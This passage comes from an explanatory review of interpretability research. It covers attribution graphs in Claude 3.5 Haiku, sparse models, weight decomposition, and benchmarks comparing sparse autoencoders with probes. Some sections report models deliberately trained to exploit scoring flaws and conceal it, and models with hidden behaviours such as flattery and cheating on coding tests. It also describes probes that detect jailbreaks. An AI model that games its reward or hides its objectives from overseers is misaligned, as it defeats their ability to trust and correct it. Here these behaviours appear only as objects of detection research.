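The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers turned latents down or up in the original model and checked whether other latents and the output changed as the graph predicted. Across many pairs of latents, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier latent. The match was good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These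 tests support the broad outline of a graph much better than its details.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) introduces the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might simply have learned that "Austin" tends to follow "capital" and "Dallas".

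The graph shows both a route through Texas and a direct route that bypasses it. In the first, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, while latents for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. These two paths meet at a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The direct route consists of edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

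Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Texas" latent has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" latent, and that a "say a capital" latent has a strength of 3 and a weight of 1 to the same latent. Multiplying strength by weight gives edges of 2 and 3. If an error node contributes −0.5, the "say Austin" latent receives a total input of 4.5. The researcher can explain the 5 units from the two latents but not the −0.5 from the error node.

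After labelling and grouping the latents, the team intervened on Haiku itself. Turning down the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Turning down the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When the team turned down "say a capital" directly, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

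In the most convincing test, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph that ran through California to Sacramento. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, turned down the "Texas" latents and turned on the "California" latents from the Oakland graph, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use the state as an intermediate step. Damage to the model could have stopped it from answering "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the state that the researchers had put in. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin couldn't produce that capital either. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came from the intermediate step and how much from the direct link. Some other swaps, where the replacement wasn't a US state, needed a stronger intervention.

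### Findings in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A researcher could have guessed the Dallas circuit, but some of the other findings were surprising. Asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found latents for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the second line began, though they had expected the model to settle on a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". Pushing the model towards another final word, "green", worked only at the line break.

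Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have lacked latents for the planned words.

For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku computes the last digit on one path and the approximate size of the answer on another. When they suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account isn't exact.

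Lindsey and colleagues also traced a cause of made-up answers. Latents for being unable to answer are active by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model hasn't learned the fact in question, this suppression can lead it to make up an answer instead of declining.

The case closest to a worrying behaviour came from a different model, which other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in an automated scoring system and not to disclose this. A latent for these flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, whatever the topic. Suppressing it and related latents cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested closing verse to a poem from about 48% to 12%.

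The method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though that figure is a rough judgement. The published cases come from that quarter, so they show that Haiku contains these mechanisms but not how often it uses them. Each graph also covers only a small part of what the model does on the prompt.

### Attention, error nodes and other prompts

When attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show how an attention head selects which tokens to attend to. The head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier token, attends most where they match best, and copies a *value* from there, but the graph includes only the copying.

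Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the interesting step, in which an attention head attends to the word that followed "Aunt" last time. Researchers had already explained this behaviour in two-layer models in 2021, so in this case the newer method explains less than the earlier work did.

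When Haiku picked 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the attribution graph showed that it had copied the letter next to the right answer, but not how it had chosen that answer. The researchers then found latents that mark correct answers in multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't fully explain how these steer attention. A standard attribution graph is therefore unsuitable for explaining behaviours in which the decisive step is choosing which earlier information to use.

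Error nodes hide other computations. When the team used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace the refusal back to its source. A CLT is likely to do worst on unusual text like this, which people also use to get around safety training.

The graph also contains only active latents, so it omits those that something else has switched off. An answer can depend on such a latent, as with Haiku's default of declining to answer. The researchers found that circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they had to suspect beforehand that familiarity mattered.

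Finally, an attribution graph covers only one prompt, and the same latents may not appear on another because of feature splitting. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. They could calculate connections between latents from the weights alone, but these included the interference weights described earlier. Filtering those out by how often latents are active together helped, but it also tends to remove connections through which one latent suppresses another.

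### Replications on open models

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode published a joint account of circuit tracing, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. By then, the open-source library circuit-tracer could draw attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, a small Llama 3 model and Qwen3-4B, and EleutherAI had written a separate library. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools.

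According to the joint account, the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. The behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's because the models were smaller. Goodfire used a CLT to study the circuit GPT-2 uses to judge whether one number is greater than another, which researchers had already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* concludes that the CLT found real structure but may divide up the mechanism differently from other sparse dictionaries.

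The groups also did not dispute any of the original paper's warnings, and they made one more specific. They call attribution graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show a collection of lookup tables. Transcoder training rewards preserving the information in the activations, not their geometry, so a graph can be accurate for each sum and still miss the general method.

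The joint account also reports that, on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically higher. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes.

One experiment trained the transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The gap in predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the original's predictions more closely without producing a more complete graph.

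Later work has concentrated on attention. Harish Kamath and co-authors extended attribution graphs in 2025 to show which pairs of latents, one on the query side and one on the key side, made a head attend where it did. In 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that includes attention in its graphs. Many heads may together produce a single attention pattern, so a graph that treats the heads separately can still be hard to read.

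### Training a model to have small circuits

The methods above analyse models that nobody designed for analysis. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to train a more legible model from the start. After every training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

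The models learned to write Python, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, an automatic search replaced as many parts of the model as it could with their average values while the remaining parts, the circuit, still did the task well. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary (*dense*) model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model needed it.

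The clearest circuit determines whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, each edge being one nonzero weight. One neuron in an early MLP detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark. It uses the second neuron's signal as its value, so it copies the type of mark. The circuit therefore explains both where the head attends and what it copies, whereas a standard attribution graph would explain only the copying.

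To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a circuit in a sparse model averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text. This average should shrink as a list gets longer, so the model should close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did. Gao and colleagues found that long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that a sparse model's circuits can help explain dense models.

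The team chose the three circuits it studied in detail partly because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a sparse model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its circuits, but the team hasn't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. It doesn't expect such models ever to match frontier ones.

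They therefore also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate activations between the two models before each attention layer and each MLP. The training rewarded accurate predictions when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through.

In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used simple tasks in a four-layer model. Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged model trained only on a narrow subject, such as deception, might be affordable for a frontier model, but haven't tried it.

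A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models such as Pythia-70M.

### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

VPD, the Goodfire method mentioned earlier, looks for simple parts in the weights of a dense model without retraining it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduce it under its full name, *adversarial parameter decomposition*. It doesn't require anyone to train a dictionary of features first. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, called *subcomponents*, plus a small remainder Δ:

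W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent responds to one input direction, v, and produces output along one direction, u. A matrix can be split into such subcomponents in endless ways. VPD searches for a split in which the model needs as few of them as possible on any given token.

A second network estimates the importance g of every subcomponent at every token, from 0 (unnecessary) to 1 (essential). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by

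m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always stays at full strength, while an unnecessary one can take any strength from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same whatever the values of r. Training picks some of these values at random and searches for others that do the most damage, which is the adversarial part.

This is stricter than switching off everything unnecessary at once. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important. The rule also discourages feature splitting, because spare copies of a subcomponent would distort the output whenever r turned them on. Varying the number of available subcomponents eightfold hardly changed the number in use, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available latents.

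Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 per token. The team built circuits from these subcomponents for two behaviours, choosing "his" or "her" and closing brackets. They also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

VPD's clearest advantage over attribution graphs is in attention. Like GPT-2 small, this model has a previous-token head, but its other heads also perform some of the same function. VPD found one subcomponent on the query side and one on the key side that produce this behaviour across several heads. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect. Treating each head as a separate part of the circuit would have split this one mechanism into several.

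How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on the test. With all of them on and only the remainder missing, the model predicted text as well as it had after 82% of its original training. That figure fell to 27% when the unnecessary subcomponents were set to random strengths, and to between 8% and 12% when only the important ones were on. This range is close to the 10% for the GPT-4 dictionary described earlier, but VPD replaced the weights of every layer in a tiny model, while the dictionary replaced activations at one layer of a much larger one.

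The decomposition also fails under a sustained attack. After 20 steps of searching for harmful values of r, the output was still partly sensible, but after 160 steps it bore no resemblance to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, though they haven't settled how much is enough. VPD reproduced the model better than transcoders trained in the usual way for a given number of active parts. Training the transcoders on the same objective as VPD removed this advantage, but those transcoders did worse on tests that differed from their training.

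It is unclear whether VPD can work on a model the size of Haiku. Going by its published dimensions, the network VPD uses to estimate importance has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being analysed. At that ratio, analysing an eight-billion-parameter model would require a 64-billion-parameter network, though larger models may not need the same ratio.

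## Head-to-head tests of the possible targets

Researchers have mostly judged latents, neurons and weight subcomponents by how well they reproduce a model and how easily people can describe them. Neither measure shows which to choose for a particular job. To find out, researchers have to test several methods on the same task, where they already know the answer, and include methods that need little compute and involve no interpretability. Several groups did this in 2025, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually did worse than the other methods.

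These results suggested building a dataset of examples and using a probe or a direction when you can name the concept in advance, and searching an inventory of latents when you can't. The first recommendation has strong support for detection and weaker support for steering. There is much less evidence for the second.

### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a task that is useful outside interpretability research. The task was to detect, from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, whether a user was asking for something harmful. The label depended only on the request, not on whether the model refused.

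The team expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe uses the whole activation vector and can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, but the team thought a *sparse probe*, which uses only a few latents, would have to rely on real concepts such as danger or violence.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included a *jailbreak*, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. Other prompts contained harmful-looking text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections and used new jailbreaks and new innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

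The researchers scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent couldn't fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fit it but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

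Part of the problem was that the SAE had lost information. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who checked only familiar data would have thought the reconstruction was good enough.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in an online discussion that the experiment doesn't test how well an SAE breaks down activations, because even with a perfect dictionary, a classifier restricted to a few concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. Another participant suggested that the model may have its own concept of harmful intent, slightly different from the human one, and that the SAE correctly finds the model's concept while the probe finds the human one. A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs have to be useful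 for tasks people care about, and that such a large gap means they failed to supply the right concept, whatever the reason. The reply is convincing for anyone who needs a detector, but Marks's objection still matters to anyone who wants to know what the model itself represents.

The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this difference before the final comparison. Otherwise, the ordinary probe might have learned the same shortcut, so the final scores slightly understate what the SAEs contributed.

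In a broader study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found much the same. They compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and also made the tasks harder with scarce examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. Simpler methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe, could also find faults in a dataset. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that promising SAE results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

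### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested detection and steering at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE latents and their descriptions. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. Some test examples were deliberately confusing because they used a related word in a different sense.

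In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept (c), how well it followed the instruction (i) and its fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, but a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0. An answer that discusses only the Golden Gate Bridge and doesn't address the question therefore scores 0. The table gives averages over the four layers.

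| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | n/a | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
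| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | n/a |

The SAEs' poor detection score is mostly due to how the latent was chosen. Choosing it with the 144 examples raises the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but a researcher who has those examples can train a probe instead. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so the detection test was fairly easy and gives little idea of how the methods would compare on a concept with no characteristic vocabulary, such as deception.

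In AxBench, the probe was one of the best detectors but the second-worst method for steering. A direction that separates two sets of text isn't necessarily one the model uses when it writes. A probe is therefore a good choice for detection, but for steering it makes sense to try a prompt first, then a direction trained for steering. Prompting had an advantage in this test because the models had been trained to follow instructions and the task was to mention a topic. AxBench doesn't cover tasks where prompting may not work, such as suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested.

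Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because the published descriptions of latents are poor. They labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums whose users tag posts by topic. A latent that was active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" was given that label. They also favoured latents that strongly affected the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. On several forums, the resulting latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting.

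This is good evidence that some latents steer well. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best 50 matches between latents and tags, so they tested concepts for which the SAE had a suitable latent. AxBench started from a list of concepts, which is closer to what someone does when they need to steer towards a particular concept. A random sample of 100 latents with their published descriptions gave results broadly consistent with the original low scores. The new method also needs labelled data, which removes the main practical reason for using an SAE on a known concept.

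### Circuits and variables in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

AxBench tests whether a method can find or add a concept, but not whether it can locate the computation behind an answer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) designed the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to test whether methods can locate that computation. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables of an algorithm. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

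In the circuit track, each method ranks the connections in the model by importance. The researchers then build circuits of different sizes from the ranking, from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them, and measure the faithfulness of each. One of their two scores is the average distance between faithfulness and 1:

distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

where f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the connections. If faithfulness were 0.6 at every size, the distance would be 0.4. This avoids judging a method by a single circuit whose size happens to suit it. The other score is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards parts that help the model give the right answer.

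For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, compared with 0.27 for the best methods that ranked whole components and 0.02 for the best methods that ranked single connections. Part of the difference between the two kinds of method comes from the scoring, which counts a component as all of its outgoing connections and so makes circuits of whole components look large.

The most reliable method overall was a form of *attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once. Patching each connection separately measures these effects exactly, but it wasn't always better. It scored 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where the estimate scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because testing connections one at a time can miss what happens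 when several change together. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best distance was 0.01 for IOI but 0.18 for the harder of two sets of school science questions, so good results on IOI, researchers' favourite task, may not predict results on other tasks.

The variable track starts from an algorithm that the researchers think the model follows. For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a 1 from the units to the tens, while for 30 + 47 it carries nothing. If a method has found where the model stores the carry, patching that part from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such patches that give the predicted answer. The table shows averages over layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

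| Variable | Directions trained to match it | Single coordinates | SAE latents | Whole activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right multiple-choice answer | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried 1 in a sum | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

The trained directions had an advantage because the method learned them from the variable itself. The next two methods, SAE latents and single coordinates of the activation vector, used the variable only to select from existing parts, so comparing them with each other is fairer. The SAE latents did no better than the single coordinates. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but in this table they belong to the residual stream, so the result doesn't directly test Cammarata's claims about MLP neurons. It is still disappointing, because SAEs are meant to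 separate features that overlap in the stream.

The last row shows a weakness of the benchmark. The researchers know the right answer to each sum but only guess at the model's algorithm, so a low score may mean that the guess was wrong rather than that the method failed. Even at the best layer, the trained directions matched the carried 1 in only 65% of cases, and in Gemma 2 2B all the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no variable for the carried 1, or may store it in a form that a direction can't capture. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described earlier, seems to add by combining a path for the last digit with one for the approximate size of the answer.

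Later in 2025, the benchmark was used for a competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The only team in the variable track added a simple nonlinear function to the trained directions, which raised the average score for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 but left the score for the carried 1 at 53. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can "find" a variable that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can memorise its labels. In the circuit track, combining several methods improved results, as did dropping connections whose effect changed sign between samples. No entry was best on both scores, so researchers still have to choose between finding the parts that help the model answer correctly and finding everything that affects its answer.

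### Concepts that nobody named beforehand

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the tests of detection and steering all began with a concept the researchers supplied. They argue that SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept. The concept can be familiar, as long as the researcher couldn't have known in advance that it was the relevant one.

Their main example is a study by Movva and co-authors on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent whole headlines and selected the latents that predicted clicks. A language model described each latent, and the description became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about surprise get more clicks. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods based on topics and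 word sequences. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. The comparison had proper baselines, though Movva co-wrote both the study and the paper that cites it in defence of SAEs.

Peng and colleagues also explain why the flaws of SAEs do less harm here. Once researchers get the idea of "surprise" from a latent, they can label the headlines for surprise directly and no longer need the latent. If it missed half the surprising headlines or had a misleading description, they will find that out from the labels. When a latent is used as a detector, there is no such check, so every case it misses is an error.

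However, most of these successes concern data rather than models. The headline study explains what readers click on, and another study that Peng and colleagues cite found that people who rated AI responses often preferred toxic ones. Smith and colleagues' discovery about question marks was also about a dataset. Peng and colleagues also cite the discovery that Haiku plans its rhymes. That discovery does concern a model, but it didn't come from a head-to-head test in which other methods had the same chance to find the plan.

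An inventory of features may also leave out most of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. Real activations may be easier or harder to break down than this artificial data.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An *auditing game* tests discovery inside a model more directly. In the best-known one, Marks and co-authors (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

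Supporters of SAEs often cite the game, and the DeepMind team names it as an example of the exploratory work they still find promising. But the game tested whole investigations, and four teams with one model are too few to rank the tools. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which looks through training data for passages with a similar meaning, was a good baseline. The game shows that blinded investigators can find a hidden objective, but not whether they need an inventory of latents to do it.

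Human teams also can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B instead of a single model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and further training had made it less likely to disclose it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

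With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In *text completion*, the model continues plain text outside the chat format, and in *prefilling*, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. When a second language model generated many varied prompts for these techniques, success rose to 58.0% with text completion and 51.6% with prefilling. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the model began to report faults it didn't have.

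SAEs did help in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only in conversations about specific laws. On one such model, the agent detected the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents about regulation and criticism of government gave it ideas for questions. Text completion and prefilling with generated prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

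In another case, latents pointed towards competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have followed the clue. The SAE tool was also limited because it showed latents from 50 fixed, general prompts, which may never trigger a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. Goodfire had also trained the SAEs on ordinary Llama, before anyone added the hidden behaviours, so there was no reason to expect them to contain a latent for the new behaviour itself.

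The result weakens the second half of the rule, because varied prompting may find an unknown concept sooner than an inventory, and with fewer resources. But this advantage depended on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which is the kind of text this tool elicits. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model that hides something without being deliberately trained to.

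### Known concepts without clean examples

The rule also assumes that researchers have data for any concept they already know. Marks thinks interpretability may be most valuable when they lack that data. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI system tells people what it believes or what it thinks they believe. Both concepts are easy to name, but they lead to the same answer whenever the person is right. To tell them apart, the researcher needs questions on which the person is wrong and someone else knows it. Those are hard to collect on subjects where the AI knows more than its overseers.

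Marks and co-authors studied a simpler version in 2024, using a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies, partly by relying on gender. They inspected the latents the classifier used and switched off those that seemed to be about gender, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words from the text also did well, so the task was easier than it had seemed. One participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often in practice, since researchers willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into making better data. The disagreement is about how often such data is impossible to make, which none of these benchmarks measures.

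Even good data may not cover every combination of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines this problem under superposition. The training data might contain features 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Linear probes and SAEs can both fail on the new pair, because different combinations of features can produce the same activations, and no straight line can then separate them correctly. The near-perfect probe for harmful intent shows that such failures don't happen on every unfamiliar prompt, but the risk is still a reason to test probes on new combinations of familiar concepts as well as on new wording.

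### How far the benchmarks reach

Apart from AuditBench, the comparisons of methods inside language models used models of nine billion parameters or fewer, and most of the SAEs came from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection. The tasks were also short: labelling a prompt, putting a topic into a reply or explaining the choice of one answer.

The benchmarks also provide little evidence about how the best target changes with model size. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, GPT-2 small got 0% of the additions and 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions right, so there was no working computation to look for. IOI was the only task on which the researchers could compare circuits in all four models. AxBench tested two sizes of Gemma 2 on the same kind of task. Between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models, the average steering score for prompting rose from 0.71 to 1.07,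 while the score for SAE latents stayed at about 0.16. Two models from one family are barely enough to show a trend, but if the pattern continued, latents would fall further behind prompting in larger models, where steering matters most.

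## The same circuits compared across model sizes

Some researchers have used a single method to look for one behaviour's circuit in models of different sizes. They first have to decide what counts as the same circuit in two models, because an attention head's number in one model doesn't identify the matching head in another.

Trott distinguishes five ways parts of two models can correspond. The examples below use induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text.

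| Correspondence | What the two models share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job | Both models have heads that continue a repeated sequence |
| Developmental | The parts form at the same point in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens in both |
| Positional | The parts sit at the same layer or relative depth | The heads are halfway up both networks |
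| Relational | The parts work with the same kinds of partners | The heads rely on a previous-token head in both |
| Configurational | The parts have a similar geometry | The heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space |

Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary for two circuits to do the same thing. The other kinds strengthen the case and have practical uses. A researcher who knows that a large model probably has a certain kind of head still has to search thousands of heads for it, but positional correspondence would narrow the search to a few layers.

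One objection is that nobody will need to extrapolate once software can quickly find the circuits in any new model. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for comparing the circuits and a theory of what makes two models alike. That is reasonable, but much of the practical argument for starting with small models would disappear.

### Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models

Trott tested two of the five kinds, developmental and positional, on nine seeds each of four Pythia models. Every model processed ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head, Trott computed the average share of attention that a token gives to the token just before it:

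R = (A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)) / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. If the three shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, R is 0.8.

The highest-scoring heads developed in much the same way in all the models. A single curve fitted to all of these heads together explained 95% of the variation over training, and it rose sharply between steps 512 and 2,000. The curves of two models correlated at 0.99 on average when the models were the same size and at 0.95 when they weren't. The shared timing of the rise is better evidence of a common pattern than these correlations are, since any two curves that start low, jump once and level off will correlate strongly. The larger models differed a little from the smaller ones, in that their previous-token attention began to rise earlier, rose more steeply and peaked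 higher.

The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, they tended only weakly towards the middle layers. If changing the seed alone can move a head, its layer in one published model may be partly due to chance, and a different layer in a larger model isn't necessarily an effect of size.

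Trott measured where heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) adds a causal test, for a different kind of head that seemed to specialise in resolving ambiguous words. Ablating these heads hurt performance more than ablating comparison heads in both Pythia 14M and Pythia 410M. The difference first appeared at around 1,000 training steps in both models, but in the larger one the effect was small, and it was absent at the layer that did the task best.

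### Four tasks across the Pythia sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, published a year earlier, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits. They used indirect object identification (IOI) and three other simple tasks: choosing a pronoun that fits a name, matching a verb to its subject, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They used an automatic method to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and at 154 points in training.

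The models learned each task after a similar amount of training, and all but the smallest ended up performing about equally well. Larger models didn't always learn faster. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. The attention heads that the tasks depend on formed as performance rose or just before. Name movers, for instance, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens.

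To find out whether the algorithm stayed the same, the team took the steps of the original IOI circuit and measured how much the model relied on each one. For the step in which S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, the measure is

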